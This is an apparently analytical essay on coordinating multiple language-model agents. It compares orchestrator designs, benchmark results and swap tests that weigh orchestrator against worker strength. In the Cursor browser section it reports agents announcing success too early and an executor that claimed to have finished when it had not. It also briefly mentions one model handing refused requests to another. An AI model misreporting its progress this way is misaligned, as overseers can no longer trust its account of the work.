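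The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reprints Sakana AI's scores on 11 benchmarks. Fugu Ultra beat all three workers on seven, tied with the best worker on one and scored slightly below the best on three. Sakana AI took the workers' scores from the companies that make those models, so small differences may reflect different test conditions.

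None of these publications gives a numerical score for perfect routing, but their tables allow a cruder comparison with a fixed rule that sends every question in a benchmark to the single model that did best on it. A trained orchestrator should at least beat that rule.

| Network | Best single model | Best model for each benchmark | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY, 4 benchmarks, limited output | 67.60 | 69.03 | 70.44 |
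| Conductor, the same 4 benchmarks | 67.60 | 69.03 | 72.35 |
| Conductor, 7 benchmarks, full effort | 74.78 | 75.82 | 77.27 |
| Fugu, 11 benchmarks | 70.49 | 72.84 | 71.89 |
| Fugu Ultra, 11 benchmarks | 70.49 | 72.84 | 74.37 |

Four networks beat the fixed rule, but the rule alone would have achieved between 30% and 61% of their gains over the best single model. Standard Fugu, which only routes, did slightly worse than the rule. The comparison favours the rule, which picks each benchmark's best model with hindsight and assumes that questions arrive labelled by benchmark. Even so, the comparison shows how much of the advantage comes from differences in the workers' strengths that a lookup table could exploit.

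The Conductor may have done more than routing. With the same workers, it beat TRINITY by 1.3 to 2.8 points on three of the four shared benchmarks, and TRINITY was already close to the perfect-routing score on those three. This inference is plausible, but confirming it would require the exact perfect-routing scores.

Early users were less impressed with Fugu than its benchmarks suggested. The Decoder reports that the researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow", taking 30 minutes on his usual programming tests, and thought its results were fine but not as good as those of Anthropic's Fable 5. Another user thought its work on a 3D graphics task was notably worse than GPT-5.5's. Several praised its code reviews. When one tester had two systems build a clone of the same game, Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the tester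 preferred the Opus version. These are anecdotes from the first days after release, and by December Sakana AI was offering a version called Fugu Max, according to its *Sakana Startup Program* announcement (2026).

Outsiders cannot easily find out what the orchestrator contributes. *How Fugu Is Implemented*, a technical analysis from outside Sakana AI, notes that the public code only installs access to a closed service. The company presents Fugu as protection against dependence on a single supplier, but The Decoder points out that it still depends on whichever models are in its pool. If several leading suppliers withdrew at once, the same small orchestrator would direct a much weaker network.

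### Short tasks and capable workers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short tasks with known answers. Training requires those answers because the orchestrator learns only from whether the network got the question right. As with the markets, this leaves out most open-ended work. Some complaints about Fugu concerned games and graphics, where a program can pass its tests and still disappoint the person who asked for it.

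Short tasks also offer little opportunity for re-planning. The Conductor normally writes its whole plan before any worker starts. Nielsen and colleagues trained a variant that could read the network's answer and write a second plan, which raised the average score on three unfamiliar benchmarks from 61.9% to 63.0%.

Newer methods, such as *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), re-plan after every round. To learn which decisions helped, Liu and colleagues return to a point in a finished run, have the orchestrator decide again, and compare the outcomes. Their system beat the strongest rival by 0.7 to 3.8 points on each of seven benchmarks covering mathematics, acting in an environment and in-depth research. These tasks are longer, but training still depends on a reference answer at the end.

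The workers were also very capable, and most of the networks' ability came from them. When Su and colleagues gave their orchestrator different models from those it had trained with, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, though it still beat six models that had not been trained for the role. After extra training with varying sets of workers, the Conductor outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% without using frontier models. Its workers were open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters each, but they were generalists too.

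Finally, a small language model can still have broad knowledge. TRINITY has fewer than 20,000 trained parameters, but it builds on Qwen3-0.6B, whose 600 million parameters were already trained on a very wide range of text. Qwen3-0.6B can probably recognise a legal question, a chemistry question and a request for a poem, even if it handles all three badly. Such an orchestrator counts as weak coordination because it is much weaker than its workers, but it has some knowledge of almost every field. None of these experiments used an orchestrator that lacked knowledge of most subjects. That would be a harder test of the objection, as would giving a trained router kinds of task that were absent from its training.

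## Coordinating with a frontier model

Small trained orchestrators learn from tasks with known answers, which long, open-ended projects lack. For such projects, developers usually put a frontier model in charge and rely on its general ability to handle whatever comes up. This is the arrangement the objection describes, with a generalist directing helpers. Accounts of a few large projects show in some detail which decisions needed the generalist.

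### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the feature that lets Claude research a question on the web. The orchestrator ran on Claude Opus 4, then the company's strongest model, and the workers ran on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.

The orchestrator worked out a strategy and saved it outside its context window, because a long job could exceed the window's 200,000-token limit and lose the plan. It then started three to five workers at once, each with a part of the question. Each worker ran its own searches and returned a summary of its findings. The orchestrator combined the findings and either started more workers or stopped. A separate agent then matched the claims in the report to their sources.

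On Anthropic's internal research test, this network outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The network divided the job among its workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a network about 15 times as many. Anthropic thinks such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both dividing the work and doing more of it.

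Opus 4 did not coordinate other agents well without help. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's list of early errors, which included starting 50 workers for a simple question and searching endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic dealt with these mostly by rewriting the prompts. It found that every worker's brief needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Human testers also noticed that the agents chose content farms over academic papers, a bias the orchestrator had not corrected.

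### Cursor's browser

Early in 2026 Cursor, the company that gave up on coordinating agents with locks, published two accounts of using agents to write a web browser from scratch. The project began when Wilson Lin asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to plan and build a simple browser engine. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project and kept announcing success too early. Cursor moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more exactly, and began running many agents at once. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes four designs.

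**Equal agents.** Cursor gave every agent the same role and a shared file for seeing what the others were doing and claiming work. Agents held the lock on this file for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them produced as much as one to three would have. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected out-of-date edits. This reduced the waiting, but Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents became risk-averse, making small, safe changes while none took on the difficult parts. Carlini's 16 agents had managed without an orchestrator while their work consisted of hundreds of separate failing tests, but a browser also has large components that one agent must take on as a whole.

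In the fixed-plan design, a planner set out the approach and the deliverables, an executor was responsible for getting workers to carry them out, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Because planning ended before the work began, agents that started in a bad direction could not change course until the next round.

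**One continuous executor.** Cursor removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went. The executor had to explore the code, plan, start workers, check on them, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was done. It slept at random, stopped its workers, did the coding itself and claimed to have finished when it had not. Lin attributes these failures to the number of roles. This seems right, since similar models had handled several of the same roles well when each role had its own agent.

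**Recursive planners.** A root planner owned the whole project, wrote tasks and did no coding. If a part of the project was large enough, the planner created a subplanner that owned only that part and could divide it again. Workers took tasks without knowing about the larger system or talking to one another. Each worked on its own copy of the code and sent one report to the planner that had requested the task, including any doubts and departures from the plan. The planner could then revise its plan without waiting for the other workers.

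The last design ran for a week without human intervention. It used up to several hundred agents, which made up to about 1,000 commits (saved code changes) an hour and wrote more than a million lines of code.

Cursor had also used an integrator, a single agent that checked and merged everyone's changes. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. Without that requirement, the error rate stayed small and steady. Lin suggests that an agent could clean up a copy of the code before each release.

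Planning therefore needed an agent in charge of it, but merging did not. This may be true only of software, where version control flags conflicting edits and a compiler rejects many bad combinations. There are no comparable checks for merging market news with a revenue trend.

The browser was a research project with known flaws, and Cursor did not compare the designs under controlled conditions. Besides the root planner, people also directed the work through instructions, which they revised between runs. Agents told to implement the web's technical specifications went deep into rarely used features, and the first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser. Lin attributes both failures to the instructions.

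Cursor also found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI trained the Codex model specifically for coding. This is only one company's impression, but it suggests that planning a software project draws on broader abilities than writing the code, as the objection implies.

### An orchestrator that can only delegate

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from execution more strictly. Its orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it never searches the web, runs a command or edits a file itself. To delegate, it specifies a new worker's instructions, context, tools and model. The worker gets up to 50 steps and returns a summary, any files it produced and any error messages. The orchestrator has to give an answer after at most ten attempts.

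In the main tests, the orchestrator was Gemini-3-Flash, and the strongest configuration used the same model for the workers. The tests were GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require a general-purpose assistant to search the web and handle files; 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0; and 100 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, Ruan and colleagues also ran Gemini-3-Flash as a single agent in a simple loop.

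| Benchmark | Single agent, one attempt | Single agent, at least one success in three attempts | Orchestrator and workers, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 49.1% | 66.1% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28.6% | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |

One model filled both roles, so the gain did not come from combining different abilities. On the software faults, the network solved as many tasks in one attempt as the single agent solved with three attempts at each, so retrying may account for much of the network's advantage there. On GAIA, a single agent in a better software wrapper, OpenHands, scored 66.1%, achieving more than half of the network's gain. The network clearly beat both alternatives there, but it cost 79 cents per question, compared with 7 cents for the simple loop.

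Ruan and colleagues also tested the effect of briefing alone. On 50 GAIA questions, they gave workers only an instruction, the orchestrator's entire history, or an extract chosen by the orchestrator. They report average scores of 86%, 84% and 96% respectively, but their breakdown by difficulty implies 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The extract did best on either set of figures, by four or five questions.

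When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B replaced Gemini as the orchestrator and Gemini remained the worker, the GAIA score fell from 80.0% to 57.0%, which was still higher than Gemini's score in the simple loop. Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 recorded runs by a Gemini orchestrator, which raised the score to 68.5%. The orchestrator's capability therefore mattered a good deal, but the small model recovered about half of the lost points through imitation.

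Gemini is a capable model, but it did not choose workers well. When it could choose among several worker models, the network scored 72.1%, compared with 80.0% when every worker was Gemini. Five rounds of automatic changes to the orchestrator's instructions, based on results and costs, raised the 72.1% to 75.2%.

### Consulting a stronger model

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reverses the usual hierarchy. A cheap model does the whole task, using tools and reading results, and consults a stronger one when it reaches a decision it cannot handle. The stronger model, the advisor, reads the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It has no tools and writes nothing for the user, and its advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long.

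On BrowseComp, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 scored considerably higher alone than this pair, but cost much more. With an Opus advisor, Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a multilingual programming test and cost 11.9% less per task. The Sonnet runs with and without the advisor also differed in their prompts and in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the advisor may not explain the whole difference.

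Newer models show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, advised by the much more expensive Fable 5, reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Sonnet called Fable about once per task.

The cheap model must decide when to get help, and this is a weak point. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation reports that reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult the advisor, when it had not yet done so, raised its success rate by about 7 points. But on tasks where a model normally first consulted the advisor at its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn lowered performance by 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the model had not yet gathered anything for the advisor to assess.

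In the advisor design, a cheap model runs the task from start to finish, so in one sense the coordinator is weak. But a frontier model still supplies the plan, much as TRINITY's thinkers did. The design shows that a network may need frontier-level judgement only at a few points. The design is less suitable when every step requires the stronger model's full ability, and its benefit shrinks as the cheap model approaches its advisor's level.

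### Practice in late 2026

Anthropic's current tools combine these designs. The company's developer guide *Multiagent orchestration* includes examples in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 reviews code and writes tests. An agent can delegate to workers, read their reports and consult an advisor, but its workers, unlike Cursor's subplanners, cannot delegate further.

For most work that needs several agents, the guide recommends a third method, in which the leading agent writes a program that runs many workers in phases and combines their results. Once the program starts, results pass from worker to worker without the leader's involvement. This is coordination by fixed rules, but a frontier model writes new rules for each task. As in the Hanoi experiment, the intelligence goes into designing the rules before the program runs, but the designer is now a model.

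OpenAI has run much larger networks. In September 2026 it announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 88 hours from the first launch to the solution, 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. That is roughly one message per 48,000 tokens, so the agents probably did most of their work separately.

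In October 2026, however, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer workers and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

### Where a capable leader helps

Putting an agent in charge does not by itself improve a network. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. In some groups, the researchers named one agent the CEO and told the other agents to take assignments from it. In others, they prescribed teams or told the agents to organise themselves. How the groups were organised made little difference, and all the games were bad. A leader is worth having only if it is better than its workers at some particular coordination job.

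A capable leader improves *splitting* the most on long projects. When Cursor's agents all had equal status, they avoided hard problems until a planner was made responsible for them. A single planner can still focus too narrowly on a very large project, so Cursor divided the planning too.

*Briefing* also improves. To write a good brief, the leader must know what the worker has to do and which parts of the history matter to that task. The AOrchestra test suggests that selecting those parts is better than passing on everything or nothing. The leader's general knowledge probably helps here, but Anthropic still had to tell Opus 4 what a brief should contain.

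*Routing* gains little from general ability. Gemini chose poorly among worker models when it had no feedback on their results, and Cursor's planners did not choose workers, since any free worker could take a task.

Having a single leader check every result is slow because each result has to wait for it. In a search for security flaws, Anthropic's researchers asked 45 agents to review one another's findings and used a separate arbiter only to decide whether each submission was valid and new. This keeps the decision central but moves most of the reading to the agents.

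How well a leader can *combine* the workers' output depends on the kind of work. In research, one leader can weigh the findings and write a coherent report, although the leader in Anthropic's 2025 system had to wait for every worker to finish (The Decoder, *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*). In software, a central integrator delayed everyone, and the workers' own skill mattered more. In the game experiment, groups running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their changes as they grew from 10 agents to 80. Groups running newer models merged most of theirs, though agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 groups both shared files extensively and merged most of their changes.

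A leader is better at *deciding whether to re-plan or stop* when it follows the work as it happens, as Cursor's recursive planners did. A leader with too much else to do gets this decision wrong, as Cursor's executor did when it stopped too early. Opus 4.5 had also stopped too early when working alone.

### Speed and room, or generality

Someone who thinks the orchestrator supplies the generality can accept all this. On that view, Opus 4 could have looked up any one company's board, and Gemini could do any of the subtasks it delegated, because its workers were Gemini too. The network adds speed and room for context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues from one incident that the room for context matters more than the speed. Both are reasons to give a generalist assistants, even if the assistants know nothing the generalist doesn't.

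The most favourable evidence for this reading comes from Fable 5. When it directed Sonnet 5 workers on BrowseComp, the network reached 96% of the score that Fable 5 achieved alone, at 46% of the cost. A year earlier, on a different test, a network led by Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The difference may mean that stronger single agents can now do some of the work that used to require a team.

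The best reply is that the leader can't complete some tasks alone. Anthropic's board-member question was one, and Cursor's browser was another for the models of the time. The largest example is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a simplified version of it in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Anthropic reports that they proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines.

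The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of how theorem statements depend on each other. They used the graph to decide what to prove next and searched it for reusable results. A researcher occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the platform, considers a proof of this scale "too large and interconnected for any single agent". In November Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database.

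The objector can answer that the graph supplied memory, which would have helped a lone agent too. Anthropic and DAPLab describe failures of groups that lacked the graph, so those failures do not show what one agent could have done with it. Time is a harder obstacle. The project used about 6 billion tokens of output, which would take an agent writing 100 tokens a second nearly two years. At the same speed, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would take about 41 years. A lone agent might not need every token, since much of a large network's output is parallel exploration, but it could finish in a reasonable time only if it needed very few of them.

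Whether such a network is more general than its leader or only faster depends on whether being able to do a task includes doing it within a time limit. An employer who needs a report by Friday would not consider an assistant capable of the job if it would take the assistant 41 years. But proving 29,500 theorems repeats the same kind of work, and a network that does more of what its leader can already do is not more general. A fair test of the leader alone would also have to give it an external record of its progress. Controlled comparisons can approximate such a test for shorter tasks, but none of the large projects included one.

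## Swapping the orchestrator and the workers to see which matters

A swap test is one way to find out whether a network depends on its orchestrator. Researchers replace the orchestrator, keep the workers and see how much the score changes, then do the reverse. None of the large projects described above included a swap test. Several research groups ran them on shorter tasks in 2025 and 2026, but they disagree about which role matters more.

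### Running the test

1. Choose a weak and a strong model for each role. The strong one should be better on the tasks in the test, not just in general reputation. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, left the pair of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of their main analysis because each beat the other on some of their five benchmarks.
2. Run all four combinations of weak and strong orchestrator with weak and strong workers, on the same tasks and with the same tools.
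3. Run each orchestrator alone, with every tool the workers have. If it matches the network, the network owes its abilities to the orchestrator.
4. Run the best worker alone on the whole task. If it matches the network, the orchestrator adds nothing.
5. Give the better of the two lone agents as much computation as the network used, either by raising its limits or by letting it try several times.
6. Repeat every run, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

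People tend to skip the fifth step, and it can change the conclusion. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), automatically rewriting the prompts raised a single agent's score by 0.097 and the score of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic by 0.112. The difference of 0.015, at equal inference cost, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80).

### Calculating the effects

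Let WW, SW, WS and SS be the scores of the four teams, where the first letter is the orchestrator's strength and the second is the workers'. SW, for example, is the score of a strong orchestrator with weak workers.

Orchestrator effect = [(SW − WW) + (SS − WS)] / 2

Worker effect = [(WS − WW) + (SS − SW)] / 2

Interaction = (SS − WS) − (SW − WW)

The orchestrator effect is the gain from upgrading the orchestrator, averaged across weak and strong workers. The worker effect is the gain from upgrading the workers, averaged across weak and strong orchestrators. The two effects always add up to SS − WW, the gain from upgrading both. Jiang and colleagues use this method, known in game theory as the Shapley value, which divides credit for a joint result among the players.

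Jiang and colleagues do not calculate the interaction, which is how much more a better orchestrator helps when the workers are good than when they are weak. A positive interaction would mean that the two upgrades reinforce each other, and a negative one that they partly substitute for each other.

In one test, a planner wrote a plan for answering a question about a company's financial filings, and a worker carried it out. The weak model was Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and the strong one was Qwen3.5-27B.

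| | Weak worker | Strong worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak planner** | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| **Strong planner** | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The orchestrator effect is [(20.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 60.0)] / 2 = −5.7 points, so the larger orchestrator performed slightly worse. The worker effect is [(60.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 20.0)] / 2 = 34.3 points. The interaction is −2.7 − (−8.7) = 6.0 points.

Other benchmarks gave very different answers. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated system of medical records, and SWE-bench on real software faults.

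| Benchmark and models | WW | SW | WS | SS | Orchestrator effect | Worker effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings, Qwen3.5-4B and 27B | 28.7 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 | −5.7 | 34.3 | 6.0 |
| MedAgentBench, Qwen3.5-4B and 27B | 60.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | 29.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.5-4B and 27B | 28.2 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 47.6 | 20.0 | −0.5 | 15.7 |
| SWE-bench, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 | 20.2 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 25.3 | 22.6 | −18.5 |

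Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by what each task requires. In MedAgentBench, success mostly depends on choosing one correct request to the records system, which a plan can specify in advance. Questions about filings require a long search through documents, so the worker's skill determines the outcome.

The planner does only part of an orchestrator's work. In one set of runs on company filings, it wrote an average of 634 tokens, while the worker read about 239,000. The worker also combined the findings and decided when to stop, which are both coordination tasks. So a large effect from swapping the worker in these tests may partly reflect the importance of coordination.

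In these formulas, the worker effect minus the orchestrator effect equals WS − SW, so comparing the two mixed teams is enough to tell which role matters more. For the company filings, the difference is 60.0 − 20.0 = 40.0, which equals 34.3 − (−5.7).

An orchestrator effect near zero means only that the weaker orchestrator was good enough for these tasks. Like the small trained coordinators, it may still have broad knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a narrow model would have done as well.

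### A study that favours the orchestrator

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a network with an orchestrator and three workers. One worker searched the web, one wrote and ran code, and one read files. The orchestrator planned the work, gave out one subtask at a time and wrote the final answer. It tracked progress in a structured memory that only it could read, so the workers saw only their own subtasks.

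All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The orchestrator had 8 or 32 billion parameters, and the workers had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion. The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general-purpose assistants. The researchers could turn explicit reasoning on or off for each role. With it on, a model thinks in writing before it acts.

| Workers' size | 8-billion orchestrator, no reasoning | 8-billion orchestrator, reasoning on |
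|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

When the orchestrator used reasoning, making the workers nearly 19 times as large produced one more correct answer out of 165 questions. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator limits the performance of such networks.

The experiment shows that reasoning in the orchestrator matters a great deal. With 8-billion-parameter workers, it raised the score by 10.3 points, while reasoning in the workers alone raised it by 3.1. The evidence that the orchestrator's size matters is much weaker. When every component reasoned, the 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 22.4%, 21.2% and 23.6% with the three sizes of worker, no better than the smaller orchestrator. Within the range tested, larger workers made little difference either.

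The workers may have mattered little because the orchestrator seldom used them. Across the five benchmarks in the study, reasoning cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. A worker that runs a single search and reports the result doesn't need to be a large model.

The baseline results are similar. The 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 21.8% working alone with all the tools, only two questions fewer than the network. On competition mathematics the network did much better than the orchestrator alone, with 55.0% against 40.0%. The workers did not cause this gain, because the reasoning orchestrator stopped calling them altogether on these problems. When the researchers removed the structured memory, the network's score fell to 36.7%.

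Żywot and colleagues did not test an orchestrator smaller than 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how weak an orchestrator can be before the network fails. They also did not test workers much better than the orchestrator. In the AOrchestra experiments, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% on GAIA with Gemini-3-Flash workers. The two studies used different tools and software, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap of more than 33 points between them suggests that much better workers would have helped the small orchestrator a great deal.

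### Networks with and without an orchestrator

Kim, Gu and colleagues published a larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in December 2025 and later extended it to 260 configurations. It compared five architectures using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks.

- A *single* agent does everything.
- *Independent* agents work in parallel without communicating, and a program joins their answers together.
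- In a *centralised* network, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- In a *decentralised* network, three agents debate for three rounds and reach a consensus.
- A *hybrid* network has an orchestrator and also lets the workers talk to one another.

Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same tools, the same task prompts and a matched computing budget. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change when a network replaced it.

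| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

The range from +80.8% to −70.0% reflects the structure of the tasks. In financial analysis, separate workers could study the news, the filings and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The centralised network gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate workers, though only the crafting needed a worker.

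Adding agents also tended to lower the score once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. In the table, every centralised network above that threshold did worse than the single agent. Below it, results were mixed. Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict which architecture would work best. On web research with three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid would do best every time, but the hybrid never did.

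The centralised network beat the independent agents on five of the six benchmarks, so some coordination was usually better than none. That doesn't make an orchestrator indispensable, since the decentralised networks, which had no orchestrator, succeeded 47.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.3% for the centralised ones and 46.6% for single agents.

In the study's best-known figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised networks by 4.4. They estimated these factors from token use in the run records to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. The failure rate rose much less. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% for single agents, and centralised networks failed almost exactly as often as single agents. The larger factors also did not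 predict performance once the analysis controlled for the other coordination measures.

The token budget limits how far these results apply. The systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so messages between agents left few tokens for reasoning. Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest projects spent billions of tokens and did not have this constraint.

### Weak leaders with strong workers

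Kim and colleagues also ran a partial swap test on the 100-question web research benchmark. They paired a strong and a weak model from each company and tried each as the orchestrator.

| Weak and strong model | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Strong model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | 21% | 19% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 37% | 43% or 32% |
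| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 18% | 37% |

In all three families, the team with strong workers beat the team with a strong orchestrator. Kim and colleagues conclude that the workers' capability seems to matter more than the orchestrator's, which is the opposite of what Żywot and colleagues found.

The most striking comparison was in the Claude family, where the team led by the weak model scored 0.42 and the team using only the strong model scored 0.32. But the paper gives two values for the all-strong team. The chart of mixed teams shows 0.32, while an appendix table puts the weak-led team 0.01 below the all-strong baseline, which implies 0.43. If the table is right, the weak-led team answered one fewer question correctly than the all-strong team, rather than ten more.

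This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the study, where centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams using only the strong model. That average covers seven mixed teams, including one that combined models from two companies, and uses the higher baseline for Claude. Replacing a strong model with a weak one in either role usually lowers the score. Strong workers matter more only in that weakening them lowered scores more than weakening the orchestrator did.

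Even that conclusion is uncertain. The teams with strong workers led by 2, 5 and 5 questions out of 100. In total, they answered 86 of 300 questions and the other teams answered 74, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the runs were independent, sampling error alone would often produce a gap that large.

### Why the studies disagree

In Żywot and colleagues' study, each worker handled a single call, such as one search or one piece of code, so the orchestrator had to decide what to do after every result. In Kim and colleagues' study, the workers were agents that could take several steps in each round, choosing their own searches and judging what they found. Because these workers did more of the thinking, their ability mattered more.

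Their benchmarks also differ. GAIA mixes web searches with attached files and calculations, so it rewards choosing the right tool. BrowseComp-Plus requires persistent searching across many websites, so results depend on the agents doing the searching.

The choice of models may also matter, though probably not just because of their size. Żywot and colleagues used open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their orchestrator could do little without explicit reasoning. The weak models in the Kim study were commercial products that may already have been good enough to lead. But *PEAR* (2025), which also used commercial models, found that the planner mattered more than the executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the score was about 30%, whether the executor was the same model or the better Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro planning and Gemini 2.0 Flash executing, it was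 about 50%.

Both samples are also small. One GAIA question is worth 0.6 points, and the differences between worker sizes in the main comparison came to one question. Żywot and colleagues may still be right that reasoning in the orchestrator matters more than the size of simple workers, and Kim and colleagues may be right that good searchers matter more than a good leader on search tasks. But neither result supports a general rule, and there is good reason not to expect one, because the more important role changed with the benchmark in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

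*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, tried more combinations, testing all 27 ways of assigning three models to the roles of planner, executor and verifier. The planner could read the full requirements but not edit the work. The executor could edit but saw only a brief, and the verifier decided whether to accept the result. Using a Claude model as the executor raised the pass rate by about 3 points, while the differences between planners were within the margin of error.

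### Tests that change only the orchestrator

Other benchmarks keep the workers fixed and compare many orchestrators. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models as managers of the same small team. The workers ran on two of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models. The manager could read only text, so it had to delegate anything that involved images, audio or video. The 41 scenarios came from law, medicine, engineering, business and science. Files sometimes changed partway through, so the manager had to revise earlier answers.

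The score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the average of four measures of how well the manager ran the team:

score = tasks completed × (tool precision + read-only compliance + file precision + choice of specialist) / 4

Tool precision is the share of a worker's granted tools that it used, and file precision is the same for files. Read-only compliance measures whether workers that only needed to read could not change anything. The last measure is whether the manager sent images and audio to workers that could process them. Claude Fable 5 did best, completing 74.4% of the tasks and averaging 80.6% on the four management measures (76.4%, 98.8%, 49.2% and 97.9%), for a score of 0.744 × 0.806 = 60.0%.

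Ten of the other 11 models scored between 43.9% and 53.8%, and GLM-4.7-Flash scored 15.3%. Every manager's file precision was below 50%, so they all gave workers access to at least roughly twice as many files as the workers opened. That is a security risk, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can coordinate general work. Task completion, which ranged from 34.5% to 74.4%, is the better measure of that.

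The most informative result is probably that of Gemma-4-31B, which completed 56.6% of the tasks when managing a team made up mostly of copies of itself. Fable 5 completed 17.8 percentage points more with the same workers, so a better orchestrator helped a good deal. But the managers could also read documents, edit files and run commands, so some of the gain may have come from work that Fable 5 did itself. Each model had only one run, and Fable 5 passed 124 refused requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Xiong and colleagues also point out that stronger workers might make up for a careless manager.

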